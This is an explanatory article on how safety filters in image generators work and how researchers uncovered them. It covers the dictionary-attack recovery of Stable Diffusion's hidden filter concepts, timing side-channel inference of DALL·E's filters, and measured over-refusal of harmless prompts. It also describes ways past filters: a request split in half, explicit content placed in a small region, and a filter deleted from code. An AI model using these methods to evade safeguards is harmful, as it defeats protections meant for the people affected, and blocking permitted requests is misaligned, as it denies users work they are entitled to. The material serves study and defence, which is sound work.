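# Hidden safety filters and hidden vocabularies in text-to-image systems

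## How image generators read prompts and where filters sit

A text-to-image system is a program that draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The technology reached a wide public in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

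Companies that run text-to-image systems add safety filters, components that block a prompt or an image because of its content, and some also alter the prompt before generating the image. They often don't disclose the rules, so researchers have had to work them out from code, response times and error messages. Researchers have also found that some strings that belong to no language produce consistent pictures, which led to the claim that image generators have a hidden vocabulary. Both the filters and the apparent vocabulary depend on how the system turns a prompt into a picture.

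### From words to numbers

A neural network works on numbers, so an image generator given a harmless prompt such as "a dog asleep beside a bicycle" first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The usual way to build that list is byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted for translation software in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often in a body of text into a new symbol, and repeats. The finished list contains the original characters plus one new symbol per merge.

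In a toy example, Sennrich and colleagues ran the procedure on four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A few merges yield the pieces "low" and "er", so the procedure can split "lower", which is not among the four words, into "low" and "er". A string that nobody has ever typed also breaks into familiar fragments, or into single letters if nothing longer fits. An image generator built this way converts a made-up word into tokens like any other text, with no step that would report it as unknown.

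A text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion took their text encoders from CLIP, an OpenAI model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP's encoder has a vocabulary of 49,152 lower-case tokens and accepts at most 76 tokens at a time.

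CLIP consists of two encoders, one for text and one for images. To train them, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training round took a batch of N matching pairs, compared every caption with every image, and adjusted both encoders so that the N true pairs became more alike and the N² − N false pairs less alike. The researchers used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each round involved more than a billion comparisons.

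This training makes text embeddings comparable with image embeddings. Two networks trained separately would produce lists of numbers with no common scale. CLIP's encoders both project into the same space, and they could reduce the training error only by placing a photograph of a sleeping dog near the words for it. *The Market in the Model* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the result as a geometry in which two pictures of dogs lie close together and a dog and a bicycle lie far apart. CLIP's developers first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but gave that up as too slow. Matching whole captions to images is easier, and it probably makes the embedding a better guide to a text's subject than to its grammar.

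The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of two lists and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a caption has the embedding (3, 4) and a photograph has the embedding (4, 3). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each embedding has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A second photograph with the embedding (−4, 3) would score (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0, which means its embedding is at a right angle to the caption's.

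### From numbers to a picture

Stable Diffusion uses a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to save computing power. One network compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into pixels. If it shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid. To make a new picture, the system fills a grid with random noise. A second network estimates how much of the grid is noise, removes some of it, and repeats this over many steps until an image remains.

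The network uses the prompt at every step, through a mechanism called cross-attention. It computes weights for how well each position in the grid matches each token of the prompt, then mixes information from the tokens into that position in proportion to those weights. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on how such models handle several objects at once, shows a picture of a cat and a bird in which the weights for each word concentrate where that animal appears.

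Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and combines the two as White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, set out:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + γ × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The factor γ is at least 1, and a larger value makes the picture match the text more closely. After the last step, the system expands the grid into pixels that form the picture of the dog and its bicycle.

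An image generator works from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers, and the words affect the picture only through it. Even an embedding that matches no sentence can produce a legible picture. White and Cotterell averaged the embeddings of two prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and gave the result to Stable Diffusion. Both things appeared in 41.5% of the images, and neither appeared in only 3.3%. These figures cover only pairs for which averaging worked at all; "cat" and "dog" gave a hybrid animal.

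Not every generator follows this plan. *A-STAR* notes that the text encoder may be T5, a language model, instead of CLIP. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive image generator inside the chat model GPT-4o. Instead of using diffusion, it predicts each piece of an image from the pieces before it. Much of the older research concerns diffusion guided by CLIP, and its findings may not apply to other designs.

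### Where a filter can act

*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) identifies four places where a typical system can have filters. Three are on the text side, where a filter can examine the prompt or its embedding, and the fourth comes after the image is generated. The dog prompt would reach them in roughly this order.

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which rejects any prompt containing a listed word. It is fast and predictable but ignores context, so a list that includes "bloody" also blocks a request for a Bloody Mary. A prompt classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score the text as a whole. When Villa and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API, a public service of this kind, it scored text for 11 categories of harm and flagged it if a score passed a threshold that OpenAI did not specify.

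A language model can also sit between the user and the image generator, where it may refuse the prompt or change it. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT expanded short requests into detailed ones, so it might have specified a dog's breed and added afternoon light. The same rewriting removed the names of public figures, made branded objects generic and added attributes to people whom the user had left undescribed, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Because one step served both picture quality and content rules, it is hard to tell which purpose a given change had. Language models' output also varies from run to run, so the same prompt may pass once and fail the next time.

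A filter that uses embedding comparison stores embeddings for prohibited concepts, computes the cosine similarity between each of them and the embedding of a new prompt or image, and blocks the prompt or image if any similarity exceeds a threshold. Stable Diffusion's filter checks images this way.

An image classifier examines the finished picture. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI added a small model to CLIP's unchanged image encoder to score how sexual an image was. The engineers first labelled training images by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt, but flagged prompts could still produce innocent pictures, so they had to clean the labels. The first classifier caught only one of 64 hard test images (1.6%), many of which had only a small offensive area. OpenAI then created training examples by pasting small offensive regions into harmless pictures, and had the classifier check three overlapping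 crops of each image. After these and other changes, it caught 50 of the 64 (78.1%).

Finally, developers can intervene in the model itself. Removing explicit pictures from the training data makes the model less able to generate them. OpenAI found that women were over-represented among the images its filters classed as sexual, so broad filtering made the model less likely to generate women. For DALL·E 3, it loosened the broad filters in favour of narrower ones. It also added a correction during image generation. When the image classifier detected a sexual picture, the system ran the prompt again and steered the noise removal away from whatever had triggered the classifier. Neither measure produces an error message, so users cannot easily tell whether developers removed a capability or the model never had it.

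### What current systems use

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a recent arrangement. Language models check a request against policy before it reaches the generator. A "safety reasoning model", trained to interpret both text and pictures, then examines all of the generator's inputs and the image it produces. OpenAI also filters the training data. The card doesn't mention blocklists, although OpenAI still listed them in an October 2025 overview of guardrails across its products.

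OpenAI tested the system on prompts written to produce prohibited images. The main version of the model produced a safe image in 77.0% of cases, and the filters blocked another 21.9%. In 1.09% of cases an unsafe image would have reached the user, compared with 1.41% for a second version. The filters blocked 89.1% of attempts with sexual prompts, where the generator rarely produced anything safe, but only 11.9% with hate prompts, because 87.7% of those results were already harmless. OpenAI used automated labels to decide which images were unsafe and warns that these labels may contain errors. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, since few people write prompts of this kind.

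Google also filters both prompts and generated images. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, an error message means that a filter blocked the prompt, and fewer images than requested means that a filter blocked some of the output. For its newer Gemini image models, Google Cloud documents separate signals for a blocked prompt and a blocked image. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises commercial safeguards as prompt classifiers, output moderation, and generators trained to avoid prohibited content, and attributes all three to DALL·E 3, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

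### Mistakes, access and secrecy

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks something harmless, which is usually called over-refusal if the harmless thing is a user's request. It produces a false negative when it lets a prohibited prompt or image through. Tightening a filter normally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. In tests of the GPT-4o image generator, OpenAI found that letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to the other filters, raised the share of results that were not unsafe from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the share free of over-refusal from 94.1% to 85.6%.

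The rarer prohibited material is, the larger the share of blocked images that are harmless. On one test set, OpenAI's final classifier for DALL·E 3 caught 88.1% of sexual images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless ones, down from 22.3% for the first version. If those rates held in everyday use, which OpenAI does not claim, and one image in a thousand were sexual, then out of a million images the classifier would block 881 of the 1,000 sexual ones and about 104,000 harmless ones.

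Outsiders have trouble counting false positives. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on a Google developer forum, a programmer reports asking for a close-up of a determined man in a sharp suit and getting only a numeric code and a notice that the system had filtered out all the images. This looks like a false positive, but the programmer never saw the images, and nobody outside Google can check what was in them.

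The programmer had black-box access, which means being able to send inputs and see outputs but not the code or the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Villa and colleagues also had black-box access to DALL·E, but they could send as many requests as they liked and, for DALL·E 3, see the rewritten prompt. Someone with the code and weights can do far more, such as change one component at a time. White and Cotterell needed to edit embeddings directly, so they used Stable Diffusion, and argued that their results would probably apply to DALL·E 2, whose inner workings OpenAI kept closed. Some services give outsiders even less access. Kharlapenko and colleagues left out Midjourney, a popular image generator, because it has no public interface suited to controlled tests.

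A company may also disclose one aspect of its filters but not another. The policy is the rule about what the system should refuse. The mechanism is the set of components that enforce the rule, and the settings are the details of those components, such as the words on a blocklist or the threshold of a classifier.

Companies often publish their policies, at least in outline, and can change them without changing the mechanisms that enforce them. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o generator, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. Companies describe the mechanisms only briefly. In its April 2026 card for Images 2.0, OpenAI attributed the check before generation to "safety classifiers", but by the September card it was calling this a language-model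 check. The two cards do not establish whether OpenAI replaced the component or only described it differently.

Settings are the least visible. Google discloses some of them in Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, which describes how customers can choose a filtering level, switch off pictures of people and request rounded safety scores. GPT-Image customers can choose between two levels of moderation, "auto" and "low". A label like "low" doesn't reveal the filter's numerical threshold, which can decide whether an image is blocked. In the worked example above, the caption and the photograph had a similarity of 0.96. If the caption stood for a prohibited concept, a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would block the photograph and one with a threshold of 0.97 would deliver it, even with the same policy and mechanism.

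## Reverse-engineering the Stable Diffusion safety filter

In 2022 anyone could read the code of Stable Diffusion's safety filter, but the code did not reveal what the filter blocked. The filter compared each finished image with 17 prohibited concepts, which its developers had published only as embeddings, or long lists of numbers. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out which words the numbers stood for and tested what the filter let through. Red-teaming means assessing a system by looking for inputs that make it fail.

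Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion, announced a version for researchers on August 10, 2022 and opened the model to the public 12 days later. According to Rando and colleagues, the safety filter was added to the code only three days before the public release. Users encountered it in Diffusers, a software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) describes a second version, without a filter, that people could download and run on their own hardware.

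Users had little documentation. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor on Hugging Face, drafted a paragraph for Stable Diffusion's model card, the page that describes a model to its users. natolambert wrote that the filter compared images with fixed concepts, which the developers had "intentionally hidden" to make reverse-engineering less likely. After the maintainers accepted the text, a reader asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected "besides nudity".

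### How the filter reached a decision

The filter examined only the picture and made no use of the prompt. In Hugging Face's *safety checker*, the file that contains the code, the procedure has four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding, which has 768 numbers.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of three "special care" embeddings. A variable called "adjustment" starts at 0. If any of the three similarities exceeds its threshold, the program sets the adjustment to 0.01.
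3. The program computes the similarity between the image and each of the 17 concept embeddings, and gives each concept a score: similarity − threshold + adjustment.
4. It rounds the scores to three decimal places. If any of the 17 is above zero, it replaces the picture with a black one.

The code contains this procedure but not the settings. It uses ones as placeholders for the 17 concepts and the three special-care concepts, and takes the actual values from a separate file of weights. Rando and colleagues list the thresholds, which run from 0.18 to 0.22 for the 17 concepts, with nine of them at 0.19. The special-care thresholds are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22. According to natolambert, the developers set these values by hand.

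These thresholds can be far below the 0.95 in the previous section's example because CLIP's training only pushed a caption closer to its own image than to other images, so even a well-matched pair can score far below 1. A similarity of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees. The thresholds are so close together that the adjustment of 0.01 is a quarter of the distance between the lowest and the highest.

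The study by Rando and colleagues is inconsistent about that adjustment. Its main text describes a stricter test after a special-care match, but the pseudocode in its appendix reverses the condition, with an adjustment of 0 after a match and 0.01 otherwise. The library's code is consistent with the main text. A match adds 0.01 to every score, which makes blocking more likely. A later version of the file from Hugging Face, with a 2023 copyright notice, has the same sign. The name of one function, "cosine_distance", may mislead readers because the function computes similarity.

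Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19, and comes less close to the other 16. The two cases are:

no special-care match: 0.185 − 0.19 + 0 = −0.005, so the user sees the image

special-care match: 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005, so the user sees a black square

The appendix's pseudocode would reverse the two outcomes. A special-care match slightly lowers the threshold for the 17 concepts but never blocks an image by itself, so an image far from all 17 still reaches the user.

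According to a comment in the file, developers can strengthen the filter by raising the adjustment's starting value, though this also blocks more harmless images. But a special-care match sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it. With a starting value of 0.02, a match would lower the adjustment to 0.01 and relax the test for images that should get a stricter one. The default of 0 avoids the problem. Reading the file closely reveals the fault, but a tester with black-box access would probably never notice it.

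The program also recorded which concepts an image had matched, and by how much, but it returned only whether the image had been flagged. Users saw the black square and a warning that suggested trying a different prompt or seed, the number that determines the starting noise. When Boykis got a black square instead of a picture of dolphins, she could conclude only that the image's embedding must have been too close to one of the 17 concepts.

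### Recovering the hidden concepts

Rando and colleagues compared the hidden embeddings to hashes, the scrambled values that a website stores in place of its users' passwords. A good hash function is practically impossible to reverse, but someone who has stolen a hash can run a long list of likely passwords through the same function and look for a match. This method, called a dictionary attack, succeeds when the user chose a common password.

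The method needs a manageable list of candidates. The concepts in a filter for explicit images were likely to be short English phrases, and a developer would plausibly choose from a limited number of them. The researchers combined the 10,000 most common English words with two lists of offensive words, a list of body parts and the names of large Reddit forums.

The attack also needs the exact function that produced the stored values, and no documentation named the encoder. The researchers found its name in proposed code changes that the developers had not merged. It was ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP that OpenAI had made public. They ran every candidate through its text encoder and computed the cosine similarity with each hidden embedding. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the phrase. The computation took about a minute on one graphics processor that anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

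Embeddings are easier to attack than password hashes. A good hash function gives unrelated results for "cat" and "cats", so a close guess doesn't help the attacker. CLIP gives similar texts similar embeddings, so a single word from a hidden phrase could score high without matching the whole phrase. For each concept the word list didn't solve, the researchers looked at the ten highest-scoring words and tried combinations by hand.

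They recovered exactly 15 of the 17 concepts and two of the three special-care concepts. Their best guesses for the other three had similarities of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94. An exact match almost proves that a guess is right, since two different phrases are very unlikely to share the same 768 numbers.

After the researchers released their paper, someone told them that LAION, the organisation behind the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, had the concepts in plain text in a public repository. No other page linked to it, and Stable Diffusion's developers had not mentioned it when a user asked them about the hidden concepts. The list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the three missing phrases. It also contained five special-care concepts, while the filter used three, and Rando and colleagues could not explain the difference.

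LAION's list also showed that a guess can have a high similarity score and still miss the most important word in the real phrase. Two of the three guesses were close paraphrases. The third, with a similarity of 0.93, described a naked person, but the real phrase specified a child.

### What the filter covered and what it missed

All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity, so sexual content is the only thing the filter detects besides nudity. The concepts fall roughly into three groups: nine describe nudity or parts of the body, four are words for sex or pornography, and four are labels that websites attach to adult material, such as "nsfw" (not safe for work). The three special-care concepts all describe children.

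The filter's list of 17 sexual concepts contains no term for violence or gore. The list alone leaves some doubt about whether the filter blocks violence, because people also use "nsfw" and "explicit content" for gory pictures, and CLIP could have learned that wider meaning. But Rando and colleagues also generated violent images, and the filter blocked none of them. Violent pictures of children passed too, because a special-care match tightens only the comparison with the 17 sexual concepts. The tests were not exhaustive, but together with the list they are stronger evidence that the filter has no rule against violence than either is alone, since the tests by themselves could not distinguish a missing rule from one that worked badly.

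The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, using 15 seeds, and the filter blocked eight of the results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", so the pool and the swimsuit were probably not the cause. With only 15 images, the 95% confidence interval for the blocking rate runs from about 30% to 75%.

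The blocked examples in the paper all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also exceeded those for "uncensored" and "18+". These are website labels rather than descriptions of a body. CLIP learned from internet captions, so it may have picked up an association between Trump and such labels from them. Rando and colleagues call the association unexpected and do not trace its origin. Nobody could have predicted it from the concepts and their thresholds alone, and it was discovered only when someone ran images through the encoder.

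Some abstract pictures shared by Hannu Töyrylä, a Twitter user, also matched concepts for nudity and a special-care concept. To let others look for such cases, the researchers published a small program that shows which concepts an image matches, information that Boykis lacked about the dolphins. These examples do not measure the share of ordinary images that the filter wrongly blocks, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not draw a representative sample.

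The filter missed even some of the explicit content it was meant to catch. In one test, the explicit element was a small part of a larger scene, and about half of the images passed. The filter uses a single embedding for the whole picture, which represents the street, buildings and sky as well as the prohibited element. The more unrelated content the picture contains, the further the embedding points away from the prohibited concept.

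A simplified calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that an embedding's similarity to a concept were an average over the picture's area, that an explicit region scored 0.25, and that harmless surroundings scored 0.10. If the region filled the frame, the image would score 0.25 and fail a threshold of 0.19. If it filled a tenth of the frame, the image would score

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.115

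and pass easily. A person would still call the picture explicit, because people judge such an image by its worst part. A lower threshold would not solve the problem, since this image scores only 0.015 more than one with nothing explicit in it. CLIP does not literally average over area, but the difficulty is the same.

Rando and colleagues suggested dividing an image into parts and checking each one, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. OpenAI later ran into a similar weakness in its image classifier for DALL·E 3 and introduced overlapping crops, which resembles the first suggestion.

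### What became of the filter

The researchers shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had brought the model to Hugging Face. Both groups acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect, but neither seems to have replaced its concepts or thresholds. CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, keeps the filter's weights in the repository *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022). In October 2024 the repository's history still listed only three changes: two on August 22, 2022, the day of the public release, and the addition of a model card that November. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives the filter's purpose as identifying "NSFW" images, but the entries for its developer, languages and licence read "More information needed".

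Later versions of Stable Diffusion did not include the filter by default. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik pointed out that version 2.1 did not specify one, and a reply explained how to add the old filter by hand. Another thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, contains the same advice for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model.

For version 2, the developers instead removed sexual and nude images from the training data. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) compared this approach with a method that steers image generation away from inappropriate content. On a benchmark of prompts likely to produce such content, version 1.4 with steering did better than version 2 alone, and version 2 with steering did best. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the benchmark covered several kinds of content and the developers had filtered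 the data only for sex and nudity.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering more directly in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts written to elicit unsafe content. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, an automated judge, a model that decides whether an image breaks a stated rule, classed 26.4% of the generated images as unsafe. Removing every training picture that this judge flagged lowered that share only to 16.6%, and removing every picture that any of four judges flagged lowered it only to 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that a generator can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture.

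Stable Diffusion's 2022 filter was one of the four judges, so it is still used for measurement. The prompts covered nine categories, including weapons, animal cruelty and self-harm, but the filter's 17 sexual concepts don't correspond to most of them. Friedrich and colleagues used another judge for their main figures and checked whether the old filter ranked the models in the same order.

### What newer open-weight models ship with

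Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now combine several protections. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes those in FLUX.2, a family of image generators. The company removed pornography and known child abuse material from the training data, then trained the models further to suppress certain concepts. The download also includes filters that check both the model's input and its output, whereas Stable Diffusion's filter checked only the output.

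The licence determines whether a user has to run the filters. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, users of the models with 9 billion parameters, or weights, must either apply filters or review images by hand. The company only encourages this for the smaller models, which have 4 billion parameters and a more permissive licence. The larger FLUX.2 [dev] has the same requirement as the 9-billion-parameter models. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a copy of that model's page, adds that Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to check compliance.

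The filters in the download cover "NSFW" material and content that infringes intellectual property. Black Forest Labs lists violence and gore separately, among the content it filters on its own hosted services. The gap that Rando and colleagues found in 2022 may therefore remain for people who run the model themselves, depending on whether the supplied filter's "NSFW" category includes violence and gore.

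Further training puts some of the protection into the weights, where it is harder to remove than a separate filter. Black Forest Labs hired the testing firm Cinder to try nearly 4,000 prompts aimed at child abuse material and at intimate images of people without their consent. The company reports that the extra training reduced the models' failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. The test did not measure what happens if someone retrains the released model to undo the protection. Retraining can also do damage unintentionally. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on a small set of entirely safe photographs, the unsafe share of its output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

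A separate filter is easy to remove, because the person who runs the program can edit it. *Content filter is utterly broken*, a complaint about Microsoft's open-weight model Mage-Flow, describes a user removing one. The filter had blocked a request for a picture of a clothed woman, giving a written explanation rather than an unexplained black square. When the user cut the request in half, the filter allowed it and the model drew a nude. The user then removed the check from the code, and the original request produced a picture that the user considered perfectly reasonable. This is one person's account of a few images, but if it is accurate, the filter produced a false positive on the full request and a false negative on the shortened one.

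Ordinary users can also get the hardware needed to run such models. Black Forest Labs' October announcement, *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), introduces an open-weight model that runs on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. The owner of such a computer decides whether to run a separate filter.

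## Inferring DALL·E's filters from timing and error messages

The researchers who reverse-engineered Stable Diffusion's filter had its code and weights on their own computers. OpenAI published neither for DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3, so Villa and colleagues sent prompts through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and through ChatGPT. They recorded which prompts produced an image, how long each answer took and what the error messages contained. Response times are a side channel, a way for a system to leak information unintentionally. As far as Villa and colleagues knew, nobody had used response times before to study an image generator's filters.

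Most of the tests drew on 42 prompts that earlier studies had used to elicit prohibited images. With translations into 26 other languages and three versions of each text, the collection for DALL·E 3 came to 3,402 prompts.

### Comparing the two models

If DALL·E 3 had inherited DALL·E 2's filters unchanged, it would have rejected every prompt that DALL·E 2 rejected. A tester could therefore show that the filters differed by finding a single prompt that DALL·E 2 rejected and DALL·E 3 drew, without knowing how either filter works.

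Villa and colleagues sent 84 prompts to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. Both models generated images for 47 prompts and both rejected 18. Only DALL·E 3 rejected another 11, and only DALL·E 2 rejected the remaining 8.

Those eight prompts don't rule out the possibility that OpenAI kept the old filter but placed it after DALL·E 3's rewriting step, where it would have checked only the milder, rewritten text. To test this, the researchers took rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had turned into images, chose the 100 with the highest scores for harmful content, and sent them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. If DALL·E 3 had applied the same text filter after rewriting, DALL·E 2 would have rejected none, because all 100 would already have passed that filter.

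So the two systems did not apply the same tests to the same text, but the result doesn't show what differed. DALL·E 3 might have had another kind of filter, or the same kind with a shorter blocklist or a higher threshold. The same image classifier could also have blocked one model's picture and passed the other's, since the two models draw the same prompt differently. Some of the 19 disagreements among the 84 prompts might also have disappeared with repeated trials, because DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and accepted it on another attempt.

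### Checking against a public filter

OpenAI offers its Moderation API separately from its image generators, so outsiders can find out which prompts it flags. If a flag always caused a rejection, no flagged prompt would produce an image. Villa and colleagues ran their prompts through the Moderation API and compared its flags with what the generators had done:

| Model | Flagged prompts | Flagged and rejected | Unflagged prompts | Unflagged and rejected |
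|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 15 | 14 (93%) | 69 | 12 (17%) |
| DALL·E 3 | 363 | 344 (95%) | 3,039 | 1,308 (43%) |

DALL·E 2 generated an image for one prompt that the Moderation API flagged, and DALL·E 3 did so for 19. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts, and the API might have checked them only after the rewriting. The researchers therefore also ran the API on the rewritten versions of the 1,750 prompts for which DALL·E 3 had generated images, and it flagged 11. They concluded that the API did not appear to influence DALL·E 3's rejections.

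The counterexamples do not fully support that conclusion. They show that the image generators don't reject every prompt the public API flags, but OpenAI could still have used the same classifier inside them with a higher threshold. The high rejection rate for flagged prompts is consistent with that explanation, but also with a separate filter that rejects the same kinds of text.

The 11 rewritten prompts are especially hard to interpret because the researchers could read a rewritten prompt only if DALL·E 3 generated an image from it, and therefore could not count the flagged rewrites it rejected. The conclusion about DALL·E 2 rests on a single prompt, so one recording error would overturn it.

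DALL·E 2 did not rewrite prompts, and 12 of its 26 rejections were for text that the Moderation API had passed, so it had at least one other filter.

OpenAI had described this arrangement in its 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, where classifiers "such as our existing Moderation API" checked messages between users and ChatGPT and caused refusals. The test results are compatible with that description, but they came from OpenAI's programming interface rather than ChatGPT, and according to the card, the two routes to DALL·E 3 sometimes had different safeguards.

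### Fast and slow rejections in DALL·E 2

A blocklist lookup takes almost no time. Scoring the text with a classifier or converting it to an embedding takes longer, and an image classifier can run only after the image has been generated. The delay before a rejection therefore gives a rough idea of which stage rejected the prompt.

To look for a blocklist in DALL·E 2, Villa and colleagues chose 25 words and names that it rejected, including the names of political leaders, and altered the spelling of each. A list that matches exact strings would miss the altered version, so if DALL·E 2 had such a list followed by a slower filter, it would reject the original faster. The researchers sent each version five times, alternating between the two so that a busy moment on OpenAI's servers would affect both, and used the median response time.

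DALL·E 2 rejected every original word within 0.25 seconds. It also rejected all the altered spellings, but its response times were longer and more variable, up to about two seconds. A t-test gave t(48) = −8.31, so the gap between the two averages was more than eight times its standard error, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The study gives the total number of requests as 100, but 25 pairs sent five times each make 250. The 48 degrees of freedom do fit 25 pairs, which yield 50 medians.

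A quick check for exact strings is the most natural remaining explanation for the fast rejections. A cache, which stores recent answers, could also have produced them, but it would have sped up the altered spellings too. After the first of the five attempts, the other four would have been fast, and so would the median.

OpenAI's system card makes it more plausible still. It lists blocklists, informed by the company's work on DALL·E 2, among the safeguards for DALL·E 3. The card also weakens the contrast Villa and colleagues draw between a blocklist in DALL·E 2 and a language model in DALL·E 3, since DALL·E 3 had both. Timing could hardly have revealed DALL·E 3's blocklist, because the rewriting could take several seconds and its duration varied by far more than the time a lookup takes.

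There is less evidence about how DALL·E 2's slower filter worked. Villa and colleagues suggest that it compared embeddings, which would take longer than a lookup and depend more on how busy the servers were. A prompt classifier would fit the response times equally well, but an image classifier would not, because it would need a picture to check and DALL·E 2 usually took about ten seconds or more to return one.

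The test also doesn't show what else is on the blocklist. Rando and colleagues could check thousands of candidate words in about a minute, but each guess about DALL·E 2 took several requests to OpenAI.

### Late rejections in DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3's fastest rejection took 1.07 seconds, while DALL·E 2's took less than 0.14. Either the language model rewrote the prompt before any filter checked it, or DALL·E 3's earliest filter was slower. Villa and colleagues favour the rewriting explanation because DALL·E 3 did not accept or reject the same prompt consistently. A fixed text filter would be consistent if it checked the original prompt, but a language model can rewrite that prompt differently each time. However, an image classifier could also cause the inconsistency, since each attempt produces a new image.

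Most of DALL·E 3's rejections came within 5 seconds of the request. A small cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly longer than successful images most often took. The researchers inferred that in these cases DALL·E 3 had generated an image and a classifier had then blocked it.

ChatGPT inadvertently allowed the researchers to time the rewriting and the drawing separately. Its servers sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser as the language model produced it, although the page never displayed the text. The researchers recorded this traffic on their own computer, starting with harmless descriptions of everyday scenes. Over 362 runs, 4.8 seconds was the best cutoff for telling the two stages apart. Rewriting nearly always took less time than that, and drawing took more.

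The boundary had an F1 score of 0.99. This measure combines precision, the share of items assigned to a category that really belong to it, with recall, the share of the category's items that the rule finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The maximum is 1. The 4.8-second rule misclassified five rewriting times, which were too long. Suppose that each of the 362 runs supplied one rewriting time. Everything that the rule labelled as rewriting was rewriting, so its precision was 1. It found 357 of the 362 rewriting times, so its recall was 0.986:

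F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.986 / (1 + 0.986) = 0.993

The score is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the boundary and measured its accuracy on the same data. It also measures how well the rule separates rewriting from drawing, not how well it identifies filters.

Villa and colleagues applied the rule to filters by using adversarial prompts to collect 40 errors from ChatGPT. Messages about the content policy clustered before the boundary, which suggests a text filter. Messages that the user had sent too many requests also came before it. Their timing is a useful check on the method, since a service has good reason to test a user's quota before it uses computing power on an image. Messages that DALL·E had experienced an error while generating images came only after the boundary, and the researchers interpret them as blocks by an image classifier.

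The wording of that late message fits a simpler explanation, that DALL·E had a technical failure while generating the image. Such a failure would also produce a late message. The researchers collected the errors with adversarial prompts, so they had no failure rate for harmless prompts for comparison. If harmless prompts had produced the message equally often, it would have been poor evidence of a filter.

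The cluster at 12.5 seconds has other possible explanations too. Some requests may have waited in a queue. OpenAI also ran a prompt a second time if its classifier detected a sexual picture, which would lengthen the wait. But a request blocked after generating two full pictures should have taken roughly twice as long as a normal one, so the cluster fits a block after one picture better.

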